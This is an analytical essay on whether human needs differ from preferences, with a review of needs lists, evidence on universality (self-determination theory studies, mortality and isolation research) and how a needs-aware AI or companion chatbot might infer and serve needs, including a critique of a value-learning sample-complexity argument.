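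In *Human Scale Development* (1991), the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef, with Elizalde and Hopenhayn, describes an eighteen-month project with three workshops. The participants came from eight countries and from fields as different as psychiatry, engineering and law. This range of expertise supports the list of needs, but six of the countries were Latin American and the other two were Canada and Sweden, so the workshops themselves provide little evidence that the needs are the same everywhere.

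The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory to explain motivation. They looked for experiences that people must have to stay motivated and psychologically well, and settled on autonomy, competence and relatedness. Marshall Rosenberg's list of needs is part of nonviolent communication, his method for helping people talk through conflicts. He wanted a vocabulary that two people in an argument could each use to say what is at stake for them.

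| List | What is on it | How it was reached | Where company fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyal and Gough | Health and autonomy. Intermediate needs: food and water, housing, safe work and surroundings, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, physical and economic security, education, safe birth control and child-bearing | Asking what anyone needs to pursue any goal | Close relationships, an intermediate need |
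| Max-Neef | Subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity, freedom | Workshops across disciplines | Affection, perhaps participation |
| Braybrooke | A life-supporting environment, care of the body, companionship, education, social acceptance, sexual activity, recreation, freedom from harassment | Asking what four social roles require, and comparing earlier lists | Companionship |
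| Self-determination theory | Autonomy, competence, relatedness | Research on motivation | Relatedness |
| Rosenberg, as samsarana gives him | Connection, physical well-being, honesty, play, peace, autonomy, meaning | Work on conflicts between people | Connection |
| Nussbaum (capabilities) | Life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, other species, play, control over one's environment | Asking what a life with dignity requires | Affiliation, as an opportunity |

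Every list includes company in some form, which gives some support to the view that the newcomer needs it, but the lists are not independent. Braybrooke took common elements from other people's lists. WEAll, a network that campaigns for an economy built around well-being, describes the theory of human need as drawing on the same psychology that recognises autonomy, competence and relatedness.

Some of the agreement is also only verbal. Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" to mean mental competence. Rosenberg includes independence and "space", so a housemate who wants an evening alone may lack autonomy in his sense while still being mentally competent. Self-determination theory leaves out food because it covers only psychological needs. Only Rosenberg lists honesty, and it isn't clear that someone who lives among polite liars is seriously harmed. He may be right that couples should talk about honesty,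 but that doesn't make it a need in Wiggins's sense.

Nussbaum's list differs in kind because it lists capabilities, which are opportunities. A hunger striker with a full fridge has the capability to be well nourished but is undernourished. If the newcomer has friends who would gladly see them but stays in with the chatbot, a system that aimed at capabilities would have nothing left to do, whereas one that aimed at needs might still treat this as a problem. Advocates of capabilities focus on opportunities because they want to leave people free to choose.

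The distinction between needs and capabilities can matter less than it seems. Many capabilities, such as the option of buying a sports car, are trivial, so Nussbaum had to pick out the ones essential to a dignified life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is much the same task as identifying universal needs. Sometimes having a choice also matters little. For example, a village that gets clean water has no reason to keep the polluted well open so that people can choose between the two.

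### Universal, plural, not substitutable, satiable

Advocates usually claim that needs have four properties: they are universal, there are several of them, meeting one can't make up for leaving another unmet, and a person can have enough of what they need. They often add that needs are objective. Pölzler reports that most researchers define needs as objective, so a person can need education even if neither they nor most people in their culture think so.

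Most researchers also define basic needs as universal, meaning that almost everyone at almost every time has them. Hardly anything would meet this definition if people in different societies were harmed by lacking quite different things, so showing that the listed needs are universal takes evidence from many societies. Wiggins doesn't require universality, so he can call a diabetic's need for insulin vital. Gough can say instead that everyone needs health and that insulin is a satisfier of that need for some people.

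The definition doesn't imply that there are several needs. If every serious harm were ultimately a loss of health, health would be the only need. Loneliness, hunger and ignorance seem to harm people in different ways, which is some evidence for a longer list, but the number depends partly on how one groups them. Rosenberg puts safety and trust under connection, while Max-Neef makes protection a separate need. An experiment could show that safety and affection can be met separately, but it couldn't settle whether there are seven needs or nine.

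The claim that needs are not substitutable has two parts. One is that things people don't need can't replace things they do, so no number of concert tickets makes up for a lack of food. The other, which Max-Neef holds, is that needs can't replace each other. As AFORS summarizes it, amply meeting one need "doesn't do anything about the rest".

Both parts follow from the definition. If the newcomer needs both food and company to avoid serious harm, extra food can't prevent the harm caused by having no company. But the definition also sets a demanding test for each item on a list of needs. Rosenberg's "play" is a need only if people without it come to serious harm however much connection, peace and meaning they have, and that is far from obvious. Needs can still compete for time and money. P2P Foundation's *The Max-Neef Model of Human-Scale Development* describes trade-offs as a normal feature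 of how people meet their needs. Someone who gives up evenings with friends to earn the rent is making such a trade-off, but paying the rent doesn't make them less lonely.

Under the definition, a need can be fully met wherever harm stops at some threshold. Suppose a woman needs 2,000 kilocalories a day to stay healthy and has 1,500. She needs 500 more, and food beyond that does nothing for this need. In standard economics, by contrast, wants in general have no limit, although people can tire of any particular good.

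Health care fits less well because researchers keep finding new treatments, so there is always more that doctors could do to prolong or improve a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that health care needs may be insatiable in principle. Even if people need only adequate health, someone must decide what is adequate for a ninety-year-old. Miller's threshold can also rise, because what counts as a decent life depends partly on how well other people in the society live. It would be risky to build an AI system on the assumption that every need has a fixed limit.

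### The film and the company

A Bedouin may claim to need camels and a sword, while a young New Yorker may claim to need good internet access. If these are needs, there is no universal list. Advocates of universal needs answer that these things are satisfiers, or ways of meeting needs, and that the two people share the same underlying needs. EnvJustice (2012) quotes Max-Neef as saying that what changes between cultures is "the way or the means by which the needs are satisfied".

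A satisfier can be an object or an activity, such as meeting friends, an example from *Needs and artificial intelligence* (Human and Watkins, 2022). A need can have many satisfiers, some of which may serve other needs too. A choir might give the newcomer company, recreation and something to be good at. Human and Watkins allow that needs themselves may change in future, whereas Max-Neef thinks they are the same in every historical period.

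But an advocate could use the distinction to defend almost any list of needs. Whenever critics find a society that does without something on the list, the advocate can call that thing a satisfier and describe the need more generally. The newcomer's need for the Tuesday choir becomes a need for an evening with people, then for company, then for whatever keeps them from harm. The last of these is universal by definition but gives no guidance on what to do. Soper, who reviewed Doyal and Gough's book *A Theory of Human Need*, makes this criticism. The more a theory of universal needs confines itself to general goals, the less relativists will object, but the less it will help policymakers. Relativists mainly dispute that anyone can say exactly what the needs consist of.

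An advocate can answer this criticism by stating needs as claims that could turn out to be false. "Everyone needs company" would be false if people who had no company of any kind for many years did as well as everyone else. A useful claim is more specific than "everyone needs what keeps them from harm", which is true by definition, and more general than "everyone needs a choir", which is already known to be false. A system would still have to work out which way of meeting the need suits each person.

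Max-Neef also classifies satisfiers by what they do. Pseudo-satisfiers only seem to meet a need, as the cheesecake did for the person who felt unsafe. Inhibiting satisfiers meet one need but hinder others, and violators make the need they are supposed to serve harder to meet. A companion chatbot could be any of these, or a good satisfier, depending on how it affects the rest of the newcomer's week, so a developer can't tell which it is from the word "company" on a list.

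samsarana's post has a small domestic example of what can go wrong. Jimmy asks his housemate Rachael to see a film. She is busy and would much rather work until eight, but she thinks he is lonely, so she leaves work and goes. In fact Jimmy didn't care much about the film, and an hour with her at home after eight would have suited him just as well. Rachael recognised his need correctly and mistook the film for the only way to meet it.

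samsarana takes this as a reason to treat needs and preferences as different kinds of desire. Some invented scores show that this doesn't quite follow.

| Evening | Jimmy's score | Rachael's score | Total | Does Jimmy have company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They see the film | 2 | −5 | −3 | Yes |
| She works late and doesn't see him | −4 | 0 | −4 | No |
| She works until eight, then they spend an hour at home | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

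Rachael considered only the first two evenings, and of those the film has the higher total. If she had thought of the third, she would have chosen it by adding up preferences alone. Knowing about the need helped by giving her a reason to look for a third option. Someone who knows only that Jimmy asked for a film can offer him that film or another one, but if they know that he wants company, they can think of tea at home, a walk or a phone call.

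The post's other example is a stronger case against relying on preferences. Jimmy and Rachael are organising a party, and Jimmy wants mostly electronic music. Rachael has felt left out and unsafe at such parties before, but she says only that she might prefer another genre and doesn't mind. Jimmy therefore gives her wishes little weight, and offering her more kinds of music wouldn't have corrected that. Once she explains why it matters to her, he suggests funk and dance music until she leaves at eleven and electronic music afterwards.

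samsarana proposes that people state their needs first, find a way to meet all of them, and only then bring in preferences. The post claims that this is almost always possible. That may be true of housemates, who have plenty of satisfiers to choose from. But if one person is short of 1,000 kilocalories and another is short of 500, and there are only 600 to share, no amount of conversation will meet both needs.

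### Are needs just very strong preferences?

samsarana concedes that one could model needs as very strong preferences. Utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied desires would go further and say that there is no reason in principle to treat a need differently from a strong desire. If they are right, a developer could leave the reward model as it is and simply make sure that it gave some wishes a high enough score.

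Gough quotes Henry Shue's complaint that economists class a gourmet's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water alike as preferences, which differ only in how much people will pay. By that measure the child's preference is very weak, because the child has no money. This is a good reason not to measure strength in money, but it doesn't yet refute the claim that needs are strong preferences, because a better measure would surely rank the child's wish above the gourmet's.

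A more promising difference is that people can trade preferences against each other without limit. If a year of adequate company scores 100 and each small pleasure scores 1, then 101 small pleasures outweigh the company. Giving needs strict priority would prevent this, since no number of pleasures could then outweigh a need, but most philosophers of need don't accept strict priority. Pölzler describes the "black hole" problem, in which a state that followed this rule would have to spend millions on a single patient's rare condition before it could build a museum. According to *How to Do Empirical Political Philosophy*, Miller thinks that justice gives needs priority over other claims, but not absolute priority. If needs have only a large finite weight, they look very much like strong preferences in trade-offs.

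A preference still gets its weight from how much the person wants something, and a need from how badly off they would be without it. Suppose two systems start with the same weights, one scoring preferences and the other needs, and the newcomer gradually stops wanting human company after a year with the chatbot. The first system should lower the weight it gives to company. The second should keep it the same until there is evidence that the newcomer does well without company, so the two could come to recommend quite different ways to spend an evening.

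A defender of preferences could argue that needs are just strong informed preferences, which would account for many needs but not all. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes doesn't want insulin, but would want it badly if they knew the facts. Pölzler's hunger striker, however, may know exactly what starvation does to the body, still prefer not to eat, and still need food.

It also doesn't follow that the need should take priority. James Griffin describes a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment, which would be good for their health, or an extension to their library. They know this and want the library. Griffin thinks it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment, even though it meets a need and the library meets only an informed desire. The scholars may not lack exercise to a harmful degree, in which case they have no occurrent need for the equipment. But the hunger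 striker does have an occurrent need for food, and many people would still think it wrong to feed him by force.

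## Evidence that some needs are universal

A hunger striker needs food whether or not he wants it, which is easy to show because people who stop eating die. It is harder to show that everyone needs company or a say in how they live. Some people claim to do well without either, and calling these needs universal implies that those people are mistaken.

People who don't want what most others want matter most in the choice between needs and preferences. If a survey finds that people with close friends are happier, friends may meet a need, or most people may simply want friends and be pleased to have them. Both explanations fit people who want friends, so telling them apart requires looking at people who don't. A system that learned preferences would leave those people alone, which would be right unless friends would do them good anyway.

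The question can be written as an equation:

W = a + bS + cD + d(S × D)

W is a person's well-being, S is how much they have of the thing they supposedly need, and D is how much they want it, all measured in standard deviations from the average. One more standard deviation of S changes W by b + dD, so b is the effect for someone with average desire, and d is how much the effect changes with each standard deviation of desire. Suppose b is 0.4. If d is zero, everyone gains 0.4. If d is 0.2, someone whose desire is two standard deviations below average gains nothing, because 0.4 − (2 × 0.2) = 0. Advocates of universal needs therefore have to find a positive b and a d close to zero.

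### Satisfying events and a world survey

In 2001 the psychologist Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten candidate needs. They asked people to describe the most satisfying events in their lives and rate how prominent each need was. Autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory, were consistently among the top four, and self-esteem also rated highly. Meaning, physical thriving, popularity, and money and luxury mattered less. The pattern was similar in the United States and South Korea, and in a further study of unsatisfying events.

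The low rank of physical thriving shows a problem with the method, because everyone needs health. People who have always had enough to eat are unlikely to name a meal as the best event of their year. The test identifies what makes good events good, which may differ from what people need to live well. It also compares only the candidates that researchers think to include. When other researchers later tested the feeling of being moral in the same way, it was often at least as prominent in people's best moments as the original three needs. Either morality is a fourth psychological need or the test is too easy to pass.

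Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used Gallup poll data from about 60,000 people in 123 countries. The poll asked people about six needs (food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy), their feelings, and how they rated their lives. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that meeting these needs was associated with happiness in cultures all over the world. People did not have to meet the needs in Maslow's order, since they could report good relationships even when they were short of food or safety. A person's life satisfaction also depended substantially on how well their fellow citizens lived.

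Diener added that different needs "produce different types of well-being", but the poll could show only that meeting needs and well-being go together. Unhappiness might make people see their friends less, or rate them more harshly. The study also didn't compare people who wanted each need met with people who didn't. Most people presumably want food, safety and respect, so someone who thinks only preferences matter would have predicted much the same results.

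### Students in four countries

In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) asked people what they wanted. The fifteen authors include Sheldon, Deci and Ryan, so the study is not an independent test of self-determination theory.

The first of their two studies covered 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian psychology students. Participants rated statements such as "I feel I can successfully complete difficult tasks" from 1 to 5, then rated how important feeling that way was to them. The researchers measured well-being through self-esteem and symptoms of depression.

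The second study covered 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. The researchers used a random half of them to develop a new questionnaire and the other 526 to test the theory. The questionnaire measured the satisfaction and frustration of each need separately, since a person can lack close friends without feeling shut out. This time the students rated how much they would like more of each thing. The analysis controlled for age, gender, family income, and satisfaction with health and money.

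Most figures in the table show how many standard deviations the outcome changes for each one-standard-deviation increase in the need, holding the other needs constant. The rows about importance and desire instead give d from the equation above.

| Result | Autonomy | Relatedness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: satisfaction and well-being | 0.36 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Study 1: does importance change the benefit? | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
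| Study 2: satisfaction and life satisfaction | 0.42 | 0.23 | Not significant |
| Study 2: satisfaction and vitality | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Study 2: frustration and depressive symptoms | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Study 2: does desire change the benefit? | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Study 2: does desire change the harm of frustration? | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.08 |

None of the figures for importance or desire differs significantly from zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that people benefit from having these needs met even if they don't value or desire them. The evidence is less consistent for relatedness than for autonomy. In the first study, students with closer relationships had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression, but these associations were no longer detectable once the researchers controlled for the other two needs.

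### How many of the students were indifferent?

The first study included few people who didn't care about their needs, so it provides little evidence about such people. Belgian students rated the importance of relatedness at 4.68 out of 5 on average, which means at most 16% of them could have scored 3 or below. The lowest average for any need in either country was 3.93, for competence in China.

Answers varied more in the second study, but students were rating how much they wanted things to change. One item asked how much they would like to feel "more liked and accepted by those you care about". A student with plenty of friends might report no desire for this, and so might one who was happy alone. Students whose needs were less satisfied tended to want more, with correlations between satisfaction and desire ranging from −0.23 to −0.34. Some of the low desire scores therefore probably came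 from students who already had enough.

The sample was also too small to show that desire makes no difference. For autonomy, the estimate of d was 0.07 with a p-value of 0.09, which implies a margin of error of about 0.08, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.15. If the benefit at average desire is roughly 0.42, the figure for life satisfaction, someone two standard deviations below average in desire would then gain 0.42 − (2 × 0.15), or 0.12. The data are therefore compatible with indifferent people benefiting as much as everyone else, or less than a third as much.

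Other psychologists, who infer people's motives from the stories those people make up about pictures instead of asking them what they want, have found that motives do matter. In their studies, people with weaker motives for achievement or friendship gained less when the matching need was satisfied, though they still gained something. One study found this difference for particular experiences, such as absorption in a sports course, but not for general well-being. Chen and colleagues point out that the achievement motive in these studies involves beating other people, whereas competence means feeling effective, which people can do without beating anyone.

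The best evidence about people who don't want a need met comes from adults with what psychologists call a dismissive avoidant attachment style, who crave independence and regard close relationships as unimportant. According to Chen and colleagues, Carvallo and Gabriel found in 2006 that these people still benefit from relatedness. The theory of needs predicts this result, unlike a simple preference theory, although a theory of informed preferences might predict it too.

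The need for connection could be universal even though offers of help don't satisfy it for everyone. *Resource Barrier Versus Resource Drain*, a study of Chinese university students, found that the strength of the link between social support and satisfied needs, particularly the need for competence, varied with avoidant attachment. An avoidant person may need connection and still get little from someone who keeps offering to help, so the need alone doesn't justify pressing company on them.

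### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Autonomy is the most disputed of the three needs. Some cross-cultural psychologists argue that it benefits people mainly in individualistic societies, where others value it, and that people in East Asia gain more from harmonious relationships. Oishi and colleagues found in 1999 that satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic countries.

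Self-determination theorists answer that their critics have confused autonomy, which they define as acting willingly, with independence. A daughter who gladly follows her parents' career advice is autonomous, while one who chooses for herself because everyone expects her to be independent may not be. Studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece found that independence and willingness could be measured separately, and that willingness was more closely linked to well-being.

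This distinction is sensible, but it depends on how people understand the questions. In China, the statements "I feel free to do things my own way" and "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" did not fit with the other items about autonomy, perhaps because they suggested independence. Chen and colleagues dropped both, along with one item that performed poorly in Peru and another that did so in Belgium. Removing such items makes comparisons between countries fairer, but it also means that the study tested only those parts of each need that students in all four countries understood alike, which is less than an English speaker might mean by "autonomy".

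The remaining items predicted well-being about equally in each country, as far as the researchers could tell. But with only about 100 to 155 students per country, they could have missed moderate differences. The difference between countries fell just short of significance when they combined the three needs into one score, and was far from significant when they analysed the needs separately. All the participants were students, and students in different countries are often more like each other than like the poorer and less educated people in their own countries. The researchers say that samples of poorer people would be a more rigorous test.

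More recent work covers other groups. *Basic Psychological Needs, Passion, and Well-Being at Work* found that Tunisian physical education teachers whose needs were better satisfied reported more well-being (a correlation of 0.37) and happiness (0.46). *Satisfaction of basic needs mediates relationships between incremental mindsets and well-being* related each of the three needs to several measures of well-being and found every link significant except the one between relatedness and a measure of living a meaningful life. The correlations are moderate but recur across studies, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to a few early samples.

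These results don't show that everyone benefits. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the differences in well-being between people, which means many of the teachers must have departed from the trend. An average benefit of 0.3 could mean that everyone gains 0.3, or that three-quarters of people gain 0.4 and the rest gain nothing. Lun and Bond (2015), in *Achieving Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, propose a middle position, in which well-being comes from satisfying basic needs but the importance of each need varies with gender, age and national culture.

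Combining studies can hide such variation too. *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, compares collectivist countries with individualist ones, and the ten largest economies with the rest. Because some groups contained few studies, it merges the three needs into one overall score for these comparisons. That score could look equally important in both kinds of country even if autonomy mattered more in one and relatedness more in the other, as the relativists expect.

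### People as judges of their own well-being

In nearly all this evidence, benefit is self-reported. People rate both how satisfied their needs are and how well they are doing, usually on the same questionnaire, and the two sets of questions can be hard to tell apart. For example, Chen and colleagues' questionnaire measures frustration of the need for competence with the statement "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make". People who agree with this are very likely to report more symptoms of depression too.

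Mood makes the problem worse. If mood accounted for 40% of the variation in people's answers about both their needs and their well-being, and nothing else connected the two, the answers would correlate at 0.40, slightly more than they did among the Tunisian teachers. Allowing for people's satisfaction with their health and money probably removes some of this effect, because mood affects those answers too.

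*Autonomy support for the academic goal pursuit and subjective well-being* followed students with disabilities over time and allowed for how well they had felt at the start. Students whose needs were more satisfied still felt better than their starting point would predict, with a coefficient of 0.45. A cheerful temperament is unlikely to explain this, because it would have raised the first score too. But a good week before the final questionnaire might have improved all the answers on it.

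Longer studies can't remove the effects of adaptation. If people can learn not to notice poor health, as Sen thought the widows at Singur had, they may also lower their standards for friendship. People who have gone without friends for years may report being satisfied with their lives, which would lead researchers to underestimate how much people need friends. Adaptation therefore doesn't always favour the theory of needs.

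The effect is a bigger problem when people also change their answers about the need itself. After a year with the chatbot, the newcomer might have stopped looking for friends. Asked whether they feel connected with people who care for them, they might think of the chatbot and answer 4 out of 5, then rate their life 4 out of 5 as well. A researcher would count them as a person with a satisfied need who is doing well. But they could give the same answers because the chatbot meets the need or because they have forgotten what company was like. People who say they don't want something are especially likely to have adapted to its absence, so self-reports are least reliable for the people who matter most to the argument.

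A recent frustration seems to make people want a need met more, but Chen and colleagues suggest that years of frustration may lead people to devalue it altogether. The theory would then be hardest to confirm among the people to whom it is most relevant, unless researchers could measure the harm without asking people how they feel.

Adaptation has limits. Replication Index's *Subjective Well-being around the World* (2026) reports a large gap in average well-being between the highest and lowest countries, though the gaps among the top few are small. If people adapted fully to whatever their country offered, the averages would be much closer together. This is good evidence that self-reports are sensitive to living conditions. People could still adapt to some losses more than others; for example, someone may never get used to hunger but stop noticing that nobody asks their opinion.

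Different self-report measures can also give conflicting results about which group is worse off. In Chen and colleagues' second study, Chinese students had the lowest life satisfaction of the four groups, at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for the Americans. But they reported fewer symptoms of depression than the Americans. Either the two groups were badly off in different ways or they used the scales differently. The researchers had checked that the questions related to one another similarly in each country, which is enough to compare correlations across countries but not averages.

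### Deaths, illness and experiments

Death rates don't depend on what people expect from life. In 2010, Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 148 studies of social relationships and survival, which followed more than 300,000 participants for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving the follow-up period. At those odds, if 80 of every 100 people with weaker relationships survived, about 86 of every 100 with stronger relationships would.

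Illness can lead people to lose friends, so poor health may explain some of the link between social relationships and survival. But the link was similar whatever people's health at the start, which suggests that illness does not fully explain it. Taking part in several kinds of relationship predicted survival much better than living with someone did, so studies that record only whether people live with someone will underestimate the link. Most of the studies came from North America and Europe, so they are better evidence that company matters a great deal there than that it matters equally everywhere.

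A second review by Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, in 2015, compared isolation, which observers can measure, with loneliness, which people have to report themselves. Isolation was associated with 29% higher odds of death and loneliness with 26%. If isolation harmed only people who minded it, one would expect loneliness to predict death much better than isolation does. But the comparison is indirect, because many isolated people are also lonely. A better study would follow isolated people who say they are content.

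There is less evidence of this kind for autonomy and competence. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which frustrated needs were associated with a physiological marker of distress, and another in which they preceded an increase in bulimic symptoms over six months. Both outcomes are closer to serious harm than a drop in life satisfaction is. In both studies, though, people reported their own frustration, which may have had the same cause as the outcomes.

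Experiments deal with this problem by changing what people have. In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin told residents on one floor of an American nursing home that they were responsible for their own lives, and gave them choices to make and plants to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff would take care of them, and nurses watered their plants. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. This is only tentative evidence that people need autonomy, because the difference was no longer significant by the usual standard after the researchers corrected their statistics. With only two floors in the study, some other difference between them might also explain the result.

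The Bucharest Early Intervention Project was a stronger experiment, on children too young to fill in questionnaires. It studied 136 children living in Romanian institutions and placed half of them, chosen at random, with foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of about 81 and the others about 73. Random placement makes it hard to attribute the gap to differences between the children, and the result doesn't depend on what they said they wanted or had come to expect. But foster families provide affection, conversation, play and individual attention together, so although the experiment shows that children need something the institutions lacked, it doesn't identify which need that was.

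Researchers have also made adults feel more competent at a task and found that they became more engaged in it. Engagement is a weak measure of benefit, since social media feeds can engage people without benefiting them. Studies also disagree about whether people who value competence more gain more from feeling competent.

In a more direct test, researchers would ask isolated people whether they want more company. They would then offer regular visits to a random half of them, including people who said no, and record illness and deaths over several years. Many of those who said no would presumably refuse the visits, so the study would mostly show how visits affect people who are willing to try them. Researchers could learn about the rest only by imposing company on them, which could itself be harmful if autonomy is also a need.

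## How a machine could infer and pursue needs

Even if such a trial showed that isolated people need company whether or not they ask for it, the makers of the companion chatbot would still have to build a system that could act on this. Human and Watkins call such a system "needs-aware AI". Their scale runs from needs-blind systems, whose designers disregard needs, to needs-based ones, whose designers treat needs as central. They expect that large technology companies' systems will help people meet needs mostly as a by-product.

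A system must do four things to turn a list of needs into a suggestion. Human and Watkins leave questions open about each, and say they are starting a discussion rather than proposing answers.

| Job | For the newcomer | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of needs | Company, health, security, autonomy | What counts as a need. They quote seven definitions and doubt that one would suit every use |
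| Estimate how far each need is met | Probably short of company, well fed | How to measure this, and what to do when the person and the system disagree |
| Infer which satisfiers work | Choir, walking group, chatbot | Whether to represent needs and satisfiers as variables, functions or processes |
| Act | Suggest something for Tuesday | Which needs come first, and how to balance one person's needs with a society's |

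### From a list to a suggestion

Once the developers have a list of needs, the system can estimate how likely each one is to be unmet. Suppose one newcomer in five is badly short of company, and spending three hours a night with a chatbot is four times as common among those people as among other newcomers. If a newcomer does this, the odds that they are short of company rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which doesn't settle the question. The system could then ask when they last ate a meal with somebody. If the answer "not since I moved" is nine times as common among people who are short of company, and the two signs are otherwise unrelated, that answer raises the odds to 9:1.

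Asking about meals makes sense because someone who has got used to being alone may say they are satisfied with their social life, but can probably still remember when they last had dinner with a friend. The answer isn't conclusive, since some people eat alone and see friends at work. Human and Watkins warn that a system watching someone from outside may infer that they are meeting a need when their own experience is quite different.

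To find out what would help, Human and Watkins suggest that developers add analyses of necessity and sufficiency to the usual statistical methods. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out formulas for both. Imagine a trial that randomly assigns newcomers to join a choir or not. After three months, 60% of those in the choir are no longer lonely, compared with 30% of the others. If the choir makes nobody lonelier, then

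Probability that the choir was necessary = (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%

Probability that the choir would be sufficient = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 43%

The first figure means that half the choir members who stopped being lonely would have stopped anyway. The second means that someone who didn't join and is still lonely would have had a 43% chance of recovering if they had joined. The second figure is more useful for deciding what to suggest, but it is an average over newcomers and may not apply to this one, who may hate singing.

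At this point the system has to learn preferences after all. In the earlier example, an evening at the choir scored 1 and an evening with the chatbot scored 0.5, but the newcomer agreed to the choir only three times in ten. Suppose they mention that they like walking, and the system finds a walking group that scores 0.9 an evening and that they would join seven times in ten. Ten suggestions of the walking group would score 6.3 on average, compared with 3 for the choir and 5 for the chatbot. The system could still score 9 by first talking the newcomer into liking the choir, so learning their tastes reduces the incentive to persuade them but doesn't remove it.

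A newcomer who likes walking will probably turn up to a walking group, but they may not make friends there. If they like the group and a chatbot equally, a system that learns preferences has no reason to favour either, while a system that pursues needs should check whether they are any less isolated after a month of each.

### How much is there to learn?

In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), Zarncke argues that the inconsistency of human values may be a sign that a machine can learn them. Many people who work on alignment worry that values are too complicated and inconsistent for that. In Zarncke's view, people contradict themselves because evolution forced motivation through a few narrow channels that lose information. A system would therefore have only a few dimensions to learn, whereas rich and perfectly coherent values might be impossible to learn. The argument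 is about values in general, but if it is right, it should encourage advocates of needs, since the psychologists' list has three items and Max-Neef's has nine.

Zarncke supports the argument with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a system can learn a task by watching an expert. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. In driving, the features might include hitting another car and staying in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive, but couldn't confidently write down the weights for driving well. Their system succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

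m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is how far the system's total reward may fall below the expert's, and γ sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99, roughly the next hundred steps matter. Zarncke sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for a thousand features and about 120 million for ten. Zarncke concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

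The arithmetic is right, but the formula doesn't support that conclusion. Zarncke calls this many demonstrations necessary, whereas Abbeel and Ng prove only that they are enough, so fewer might also work. If the numbers were minimums, ten features would be hopeless too, because 120 million demonstrations would take a person about 330,000 years at one a day.

Another reason the numbers are so large is that the example requires extreme accuracy. Zarncke describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but ε is an amount of total reward, which can reach 100 when γ = 0.99. The example therefore allows an error of only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would be ε = 10, which requires one ten-thousandth as many demonstrations.

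The number of features matters much less than the 2004 formula suggests. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) analyze a similar algorithm and prove a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm. They believe the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's method. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the total error can't exceed the largest error on any single feature, however many features there are.

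| Bound, with δ = 0.05 | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| 2004, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| 2004, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| 2007, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million | 1.8 |

Zarncke says the direction of the argument is more certain than the numbers, and offers evidence from language models. In one experiment, keeping only four components inside a model reproduced nearly the full effect of training it on preferences. A commenter on the post objects that such a component works only because the model already understands what it refers to. For example, a model may well have a single direction for "elephant", but sending an alien one number would not explain what an elephant is.

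Another objection in the comments is that simple inborn rewards can produce complicated values. Developers train a language model with a short formula for its errors, yet the model learns a great deal because its training text is so varied. Similarly, a child starts with a few inborn drives, but what the child comes to value also depends on the people, stories and jobs around them. Even if evolution supplied only ten reward signals, an adult's values could have far more than ten dimensions.

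Zarncke proposes a test that could help settle this. Researchers would ask people to compare pairs of options that involve their values, and train a model to predict their choices. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should improve quickly over roughly the first 150 comparisons and slowly after that.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, fits the objection better. They divide human values into three parts: emotional systems that people share with other mammals, human cognition, and the results of thousands of years of culture. For the mammalian part they draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems, partly by electrically stimulating animals' brains. He called them seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. Sarma and Hay think such research could give a value learner a starting point, leaving it to learn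 the parts that come from cognition and culture.

The panic system on Panksepp's list reacts when a young animal is separated from its mother. This is some evidence of a need for company, and it doesn't depend on questionnaires. The list as a whole is not a list of needs, though, since a lack of rage doesn't harm anyone. The panic system is also less help with the newcomer, because its reaction doesn't show how much company an adult needs or whether a chatbot can provide it.

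Even with a short list of needs, a system may still have a lot to learn about what satisfies them. Suppose there are nine needs and a thousand activities. Learning one person's preference for each activity separately would require 1,000 estimates, while learning how each activity affects each of that person's needs would require 9,000. Using needs reduces the number of estimates only if activities affect most people in much the same way. The system could then learn the 9,000 effects once from many people and estimate just nine shortfalls for each new person. That similarity is plausible for the effect of bread on hunger, but less so for the effect of a choir on loneliness.

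### Knowing that something matters without knowing how much

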